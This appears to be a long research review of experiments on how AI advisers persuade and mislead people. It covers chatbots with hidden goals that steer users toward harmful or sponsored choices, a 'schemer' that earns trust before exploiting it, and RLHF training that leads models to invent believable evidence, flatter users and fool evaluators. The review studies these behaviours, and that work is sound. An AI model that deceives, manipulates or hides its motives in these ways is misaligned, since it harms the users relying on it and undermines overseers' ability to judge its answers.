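Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was the AI model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

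In the first four conversations, the adviser established a record. A helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

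The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. The adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. Experiment 3, with 420 students, was a harder test for the adviser. It ended with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

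| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (confident and correct) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (confident and correct) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Some people would have switched by chance. The researchers estimated this rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain never would. The rate was about 40% in the first experiment but about 3% in the third, so the 38% and 48% in the last row show that the AI's arguments had a large effect.

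With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't make people any more cautious. They followed the adviser that had always been wrong at a rate of 48%, compared with 38% for the one with a good record, a difference that could be due to chance.

Feedback can also make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In Experiment 3, 21% of people followed the adviser that had always been wrong when they had feedback, compared with 48% without it. But 67% followed the adviser that had always been right when they had feedback, compared with 38% without it, and these people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The researchers found that the overall pattern was significant, but did not test each change separately. The schemer in Cotra's analogy could exploit the trust that feedback builds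 by answering honestly at first, and in this experiment four honest answers were enough.

However, people didn't need a good record to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues found that trust usually started high and fell when feedback revealed mistakes. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After it had built a helpful record, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. A comparison that better accounted for how often the AI had been arguing for the truth did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, so a good record may still make the AI more persuasive.

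In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. So they often resisted false claims, but they never learned that they had been right to resist, and they didn't become more suspicious of the AI.

Feedback is rarely this clear and quick outside the laboratory. Someone who follows career advice may wait years to see the result, and won't know what would have happened otherwise. A person who asks a chatbot why a friendship ended may never find out whether the answer was right.

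### When truth has an advantage

If people could recognize good arguments, an AI would be more persuasive when it argued for the truth. To test this, Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

The advantage depended on how confident people had been. The researchers' statistical model gives the following estimates of how often they would switch to the AI's answer:

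| Initial confidence | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The discrimination measure d′, from the worked example near the start, shows how weak this protection is. At 50% confidence, people reject 18% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, so their d′ is about 0.04, which is close to guessing. At 90% confidence, they reject 40% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.49. The original reviewer in the worked example had a d′ of 1.53.

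Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of this. A person who understands why an answer is right can find the flaw in an argument against it, but someone who guessed has nothing to check the argument against. Most people who consult an oracle will be closer to the first row of the table than the second.

Discussion made people much better at telling true answers from false ones, but it also made them more willing to accept any answer, so they accepted more false ones. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a hint that named an answer as correct. During the first four questions, without feedback, those who disagreed with the hint switched to its answer 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. Participants who could discuss the answer with the adviser switched 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Some of this difference could reflect the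 adviser's record, since each adviser was either always right or always wrong in these rounds.

People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were the best at resisting persuasion. The AI's odds of success were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered the person, even after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. However, they didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

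### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared the AI, now GPT-5, with ordinary people recruited online. The advisers had either a helpful or a mixed record, and everyone they advised received feedback. The researchers called each adviser only "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These averages include cases where the person and the adviser agreed from the start. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of them and the human advisers 50%.

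Being right earlier also made the AI more persuasive, by a larger margin than it did for human advisers. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because people expect software to behave consistently, or because human advisers often defended correct answers badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI made false statements in about 5%.

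Human advisers lost more persuasiveness than the AI did when they had to argue for something false. On the last question, they persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while the AI persuaded 78% and 63%. The AI's drop fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference between the two drops wasn't significant either. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people catch a human defending a falsehood more easily than an AI.

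The comparison probably favours the AI. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves. Some ignored their instructions to argue for the assigned answer. A physics teacher with a stake in the outcome might have done much better, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a human expert.

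### Does disliking AI help?

People who dislike or distrust AI may not be better protected from its mistakes. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) at City St George's, University of London, asked participants which kind of adviser they preferred, then gave them AI or human advice in an investment game with real payments. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. Participants made similar use of both kinds of advice, even if they preferred a human adviser.

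According to Ракурс's November 2026 article on the City St George's research, *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые*, dislike of AI did not reduce its influence because people who considered the advice useful gave that more weight than their dislike. A person can dislike AI in general and still see nothing wrong with a particular recommendation to buy shares.

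*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments, 1,176 people got investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often and were more satisfied with them, but when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Dislike of AI may therefore stop people from consulting an oracle, but it does little to stop an employee from following the advice of an oracle their company has already chosen.

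Neither set of experiments deliberately gave people bad advice, so they measure reliance, not over-reliance. The ChatGPT study also gives a reason to doubt that investors would learn from experience. When participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, their preference for the AI's advice weakened, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. A sound investment can lose money for a month while a reckless one makes a profit, so this kind of feedback could lead people to reject a good adviser and keep a bad one.

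### Missing an error and declining to refuse

The confidence ratings suggest that most people in the film and video experiments missed the errors. These experiments reveal much less about people who notice an error and still accept it, because refusing the advice was easy.

The unhelpful adviser in Jones and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to separating the two problems. Participants who received feedback had seen it give four wrong answers in a row. When they were asked afterwards how often it said incorrect things, their average rating was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the helpful adviser. They knew it was unreliable, yet 61% of them accepted its fifth answer, even though each question had only two possible answers and they could have chosen the other one.

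These participants began the last question with little confidence in their own answer, and they couldn't fault the AI's argument. They may have accepted its answer because they thought the AI was right this time, not simply because they were reluctant to refuse. If so, they had recognized that the AI was a bad adviser but not that this answer was wrong.

Whether that was reasonable depends on why the adviser kept making mistakes. A good argument on the fifth question was some evidence that the adviser had got this one right if its earlier mistakes were honest errors, but not if someone had instructed it to mislead, because it would then have tried to produce a good argument anyway. Participants couldn't tell which was the case. On the same seven-point scale, they rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9.

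## Experiments where the AI tries to change people's minds

In another group of experiments, researchers give an AI a goal, such as steering people to a wrong answer or selling them a particular book, and measure how often it succeeds. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a quiz in which both sides could win money.

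Nearly 900 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone. The others discussed every question with a persuader, who was either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment.

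| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for incorrect ones.

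Judging by group averages, people were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, whether or not they had a persuader. People who talked to Claude rejected 55.1% of the wrong answers it argued for and 17.6% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.06. With human persuaders, d′ was about 1.09. Someone working alone would have disagreed with 70.2% of the wrong answers and 29.8% of the right ones, which also gives a d′ of about 1.06. Persuaders made people more willing to accept whatever answer they were given arguments for, and Claude had a larger effect than the human persuaders.

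How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the benefit and the damage roughly cancelled out. If people responded the same way to an AI that argued for the right answer 90% of the time, they would get about 80% right, which is well above what they managed alone but below the 90% they would get by always agreeing with it.

In a follow-up experiment, the AI model DeepSeek v3 did no better than the earlier human persuaders when it argued for right answers. When it argued for wrong ones, people chose its answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders on the same kinds of question.

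### When quiz takers caught the AI out

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' success rate stayed level. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the answer their persuader argued for if the persuader was Claude rather than a human. This lead shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

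Schoenegger and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while the AI argued against it. These people had good reason to think the AI was unreliable. Afterwards, people agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. After the same experience with a human persuader, agreement hardly changed (from 60.0% to 59.1%).

Quiz takers who caught Claude in an error seem to have learned to distrust it. They might instead have known more, and so been harder to persuade on other questions too, but then agreement should also have dropped among people who caught a human persuader in an error, and it didn't. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got no feedback didn't become more cautious after four wrong answers. The quiz takers got no feedback during the quiz either, but when they were sure of an answer, they could judge the advice for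 themselves. Those who had caught Claude in an error still agreed with it more often than not.

### Assistants with hidden motives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested people who, unlike the quiz takers, had no warning that their partner might mislead them. Each of the 233 participants faced three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

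Some of the assistants were neutral, some had a secret instruction to promote a harmful option, and some had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions with either kind of manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, they did so in 28% according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one.

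Adding the tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people making financial decisions, 29% of those whose assistant used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the secret instruction. Yet more than three-quarters of the people in every manipulated group called their assistant helpful.

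Nobody in this experiment lost any money, and people might have taken more care with their own savings. On the other hand, the researchers screened out people who might find the experiment distressing, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

Google DeepMind tested the role of tactics on a much larger scale, and measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice of dietary supplement. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt,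 with about half of these people. With the others, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

The researchers measured attempts at manipulation only in the conversations about public policy, using another AI model to identify manipulative tactics. Gemini used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when told only to pursue the goal.

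The researchers measured success by counting how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the AI or the cards favoured. The table gives these counts as percentages.

| Topic | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

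On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the three-point difference in success could be due to chance. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model used them. People were more likely to change their minds when the model blamed some other group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, since a model might appeal to fear because someone was already resisting it. Still, a company that checked its AI for manipulative phrases could miss one that steers people effectively without them.

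The AI did worst on health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) cites this as evidence that success in one area doesn't predict success in another. The weak result may be partly because the AI was competing with unusually persuasive health cards, which posed as reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

### A chatbot that sells books

Companies can profit from giving an AI adviser a hidden goal by charging other companies to have it promote their products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books they showed to treat as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

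After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
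| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Changing from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect, which was similar for all five AI models. Labels showing exactly which books the chatbot would push did not significantly reduce this effect. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose roughly twice as many sponsored books as they would have by chance.

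The chatbot succeeded partly by making the other books look worse. It added caveats to unsponsored books or gave them short, flat descriptions. These habits predicted that people would choose a sponsored book better than praise for the sponsored books did, although the researchers didn't vary them experimentally. People who learn about the alternatives from the same oracle may therefore reject them instead of its recommendation.

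Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, so most still kept their book after learning that the chatbot had steered their choice.

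People who accepted the chatbot's suggestion may have been sensible to do so. The sponsored books were a random selection from lists of readers' favourites, so they were no worse on average than the others, and these people lost little by choosing them. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice between acceptable options, but not how many people would have accepted a bad one.

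### Does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues found that an AI was somewhat more persuasive when it was right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked for the same advantage in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments it was allowed to lie. The researchers' fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false, so the AI's position was usually correct when it argued against them.

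The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| AI model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Leaving aside the version of GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction, some models were better at spreading conspiracy theories and others at refuting them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory, but ratings pooled across all four experiments tended to be higher when it refuted one.

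Arguing for the truth worked better on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but never rose by more than 9 points after an AI argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a mistake can damage their reputation. The same caution might help someone who has to justify a veto to colleagues, but it would not help someone asking a chatbot a question in private.

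### Correction and the accuracy instruction

False beliefs the AI created were easy to reverse. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. The correction also worked in the second experiment, where one participant's confidence in the chemical-spraying theory rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

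This correction came within minutes, from people who knew that the AI had been arguing for a conspiracy theory and could admit it. Someone who gets a bad answer from an oracle is unlikely to be corrected so quickly. If nobody knows that the answer is wrong, nobody will correct it, and the person may act on it before anyone finds out.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested a simpler, preventive safeguard by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% for the standard model to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell by about two-thirds. The instruction hardly affected its ability to argue against conspiracies.

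The accuracy instruction worked partly by keeping the model from promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it argued for the theory and still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this by choosing facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context that explained them, so an oracle that never states a falsehood can still mislead someone. Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers would struggle with this method, because there may be no false claim to flag.

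GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had the accuracy instruction, even though the researchers had given it permission to invent evidence. When they told it to promote the conspiracy theory, it did so in about a fifth of the conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. People who talked to it under that instruction ended up believing in the theory 14 points less. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the person asking the questions doesn't control how the developer trains or instructs the model, and usually can't check.

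### More claims, less accuracy

Political persuasion experiments help explain why the truth has so little advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting models to use more information. The study also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

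Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paid the debaters to research the issues beforehand and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how much further their opinions moved than after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

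| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

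The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with how many of its claims were false (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This is understandable, since 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation leave about 23 seconds to consider each one, before subtracting the time spent reading and replying.

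These results give some support to Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea of limiting how much an oracle can write. Short, slow messages made the AI less persuasive, but it could still change opinions about as well as some of the world's best debaters.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People may also put up less resistance when they think they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino describes experiments that he and S. Jung ran on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their conversation partner was an AI and others that it was a person. An AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

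People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and they were persuaded more. Participants in pilot studies had described AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with us, we often try to change their mind, but there seems little point in trying with a machine.

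Tomaino argues that people became more open to the AI's position because they argued back less. If he is right, an oracle could gain influence because its users believe it can't be persuaded, even if its arguments are no better than a person's. People who ask an oracle for facts may be even less inclined to argue than people who discuss when to exercise, but the experiments didn't test this.

### From opinions to actions

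Most persuasion studies measure only what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also change what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

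The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to act. Across models and instructions, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it. Telling the AI to give lots of information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing by only 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A mixture of all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points.

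The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already had. Much of the effect on behaviour therefore came from getting people to do something they already agreed with. This is less alarming than getting them to do something they would have refused, but it could still be harmful, for example if the AI persuaded someone to make a risky investment they had been considering for months.

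AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the last of the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, participants who talked to an AI gave 21p more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more, than participants who had a neutral conversation. The fundraisers' company had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

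In Google DeepMind's studies, the AI affected behaviour less than belief. When the AI was told to manipulate people, 62% of them put some of a bonus into the investment strategy they had ended up with, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. On public policy, more people signed a petition (40% compared with 34%), but the increase in donations could have been due to chance. On health, the AI had no clear effect on what people did.

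### The case for doubting the laboratory results

Sceptics such as Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argue that persuading a paid volunteer is much easier than influencing people in ordinary life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon notes that the average shift in one of the largest studies was only about 10 points out of 100, which can leave someone on the same side as before. He also thinks that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. By one estimate he cites, AI could win over a voter for between $48 and $75 once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

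The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Paid participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. The researchers reply that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a fair answer for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that wore off, or partly politeness. The donations and signatures are harder to explain as politeness, although the donations were small because they came out of a £1 bonus.

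These objections apply less to an oracle than to a political campaign. A campaign has to find voters and hold their attention, whereas people go to an oracle because they want its answer. The main obstacle Simon describes therefore largely disappears. Someone who wants advice about a mortgage may well spend 14 minutes discussing it without being paid.

Whether fading helps depends on when the person has to decide. It would weaken an AI's influence on an election ten months away, but not on a patient who has to choose a treatment this afternoon. A delay might protect people whose decisions can wait, but we learn little from the follow-up about how long it would need to be, because the researchers measured opinions immediately and then not again for at least five months. Most of the effect might disappear overnight or last for weeks.

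A small average shift can also matter a great deal when people have to say yes or no. Suppose support for a plan is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 accepts the plan. About 34% of people then accept. Raising everyone's rating by 10 points increases this to 50%. If only 2 of those points remain when people decide, 37% accept.

### How many refusals does persuasion prevent?

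None of these experiments directly measures how often persuasion defeats a veto. In most of them, accepting the AI's suggestion did the person no harm, and some people would have made the same choice anyway. The 61% who chose a sponsored book include people who would have picked it without the AI, and many of those who signed a petition already supported it.

The quiz comes closest, because its questions had right answers and some people took it without a persuader. Those people chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 45% when Claude argued for it. So out of every 100 wrong recommendations, about 15 misled someone who would otherwise have been right. The other 30 people who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway, because they didn't know the right one.

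An oracle's users would probably resemble those 30 more often than the quiz takers did. Being free to refuse protects such users little, even from an unpersuasive oracle, because their own answer is no better. Persuasion harms the people who know enough to refuse, about one in five of whom switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the quiz.

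## Whether ordinary training makes AI systems persuasive

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. An oracle could also become persuasive without any such instruction, because developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
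2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give any new answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The problem starts in the first step, where a wrong answer that convinces the rater earns the same reward as a right one. Suppose someone asks whether the cost of a home office is tax-deductible. One answer is correct but full of conditions, and the other confidently cites a rule that doesn't exist. A rater who doesn't know tax law may well choose the second. The reward model then learns to score confident, made-up answers highly, and the chatbot learns to produce them. Raters who knew tax law would train the chatbot to give correct answers instead.

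### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a chatbot more likely to say what pleases the user instead of what is accurate. Suppose a user states a false belief, which the chatbot can either endorse or correct. If raters find all the agreeing answers equally good, and all the correcting ones equally good, the result simplifies to

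odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q / (1 − q))ᵝ

Here q is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and β measures how hard the developer pushes the chatbot toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot agrees 30% of the time before training, and 60% of raters prefer agreement. Training raises the rate of agreement to 39% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 5. If only 40% of raters preferred agreement, training with β = 5 would cut the rate to 5%.

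Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge to factual questions, then used public reward models to score 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common where the reward model favoured it and rarer where the model favoured correction.

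### Do human evaluators approve more wrong answers?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rating-based training makes a model better at convincing real people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

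The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
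|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (judgements of similar arguments) | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions (comparisons of chatbots) | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs (two easiest tests) | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being lazy.

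The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

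In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious flaws in the question-answering experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

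Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two question-answering experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems short, but they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming experiment.

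In a reply published with that version, Wen's team say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate human raters, who have no time to check long articles. Many of an oracle's raters will also lack the time to check its answers. But an oracle will often know more than its raters, while the model in these experiments was also missing most of the story. Neither team gave the model the full story while withholding it from the reward model, which would have been the closest match to an expert oracle. The experiments therefore show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when it cannot reward the truth, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training does so.

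### A shopping assistant that knows the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that did have the relevant facts. It played a shopping assistant whose customer wanted a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. In a third of the cases the assistant's information showed that the product had the feature, in a third it showed that the product lacked it, and in the rest it didn't show either way. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

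| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature matched its information. Afterwards only 39% did, little better than the 33% it would have achieved by saying yes every time. When it had no information about the feature, it said so 62% of the time before training but only 10% of the time afterwards.

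Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting its beliefs, and had not become much more confused about the facts. A customer who asked it whether it was sure would therefore learn little from the reply, even though the model contained better information.

### Training on users' own ratings

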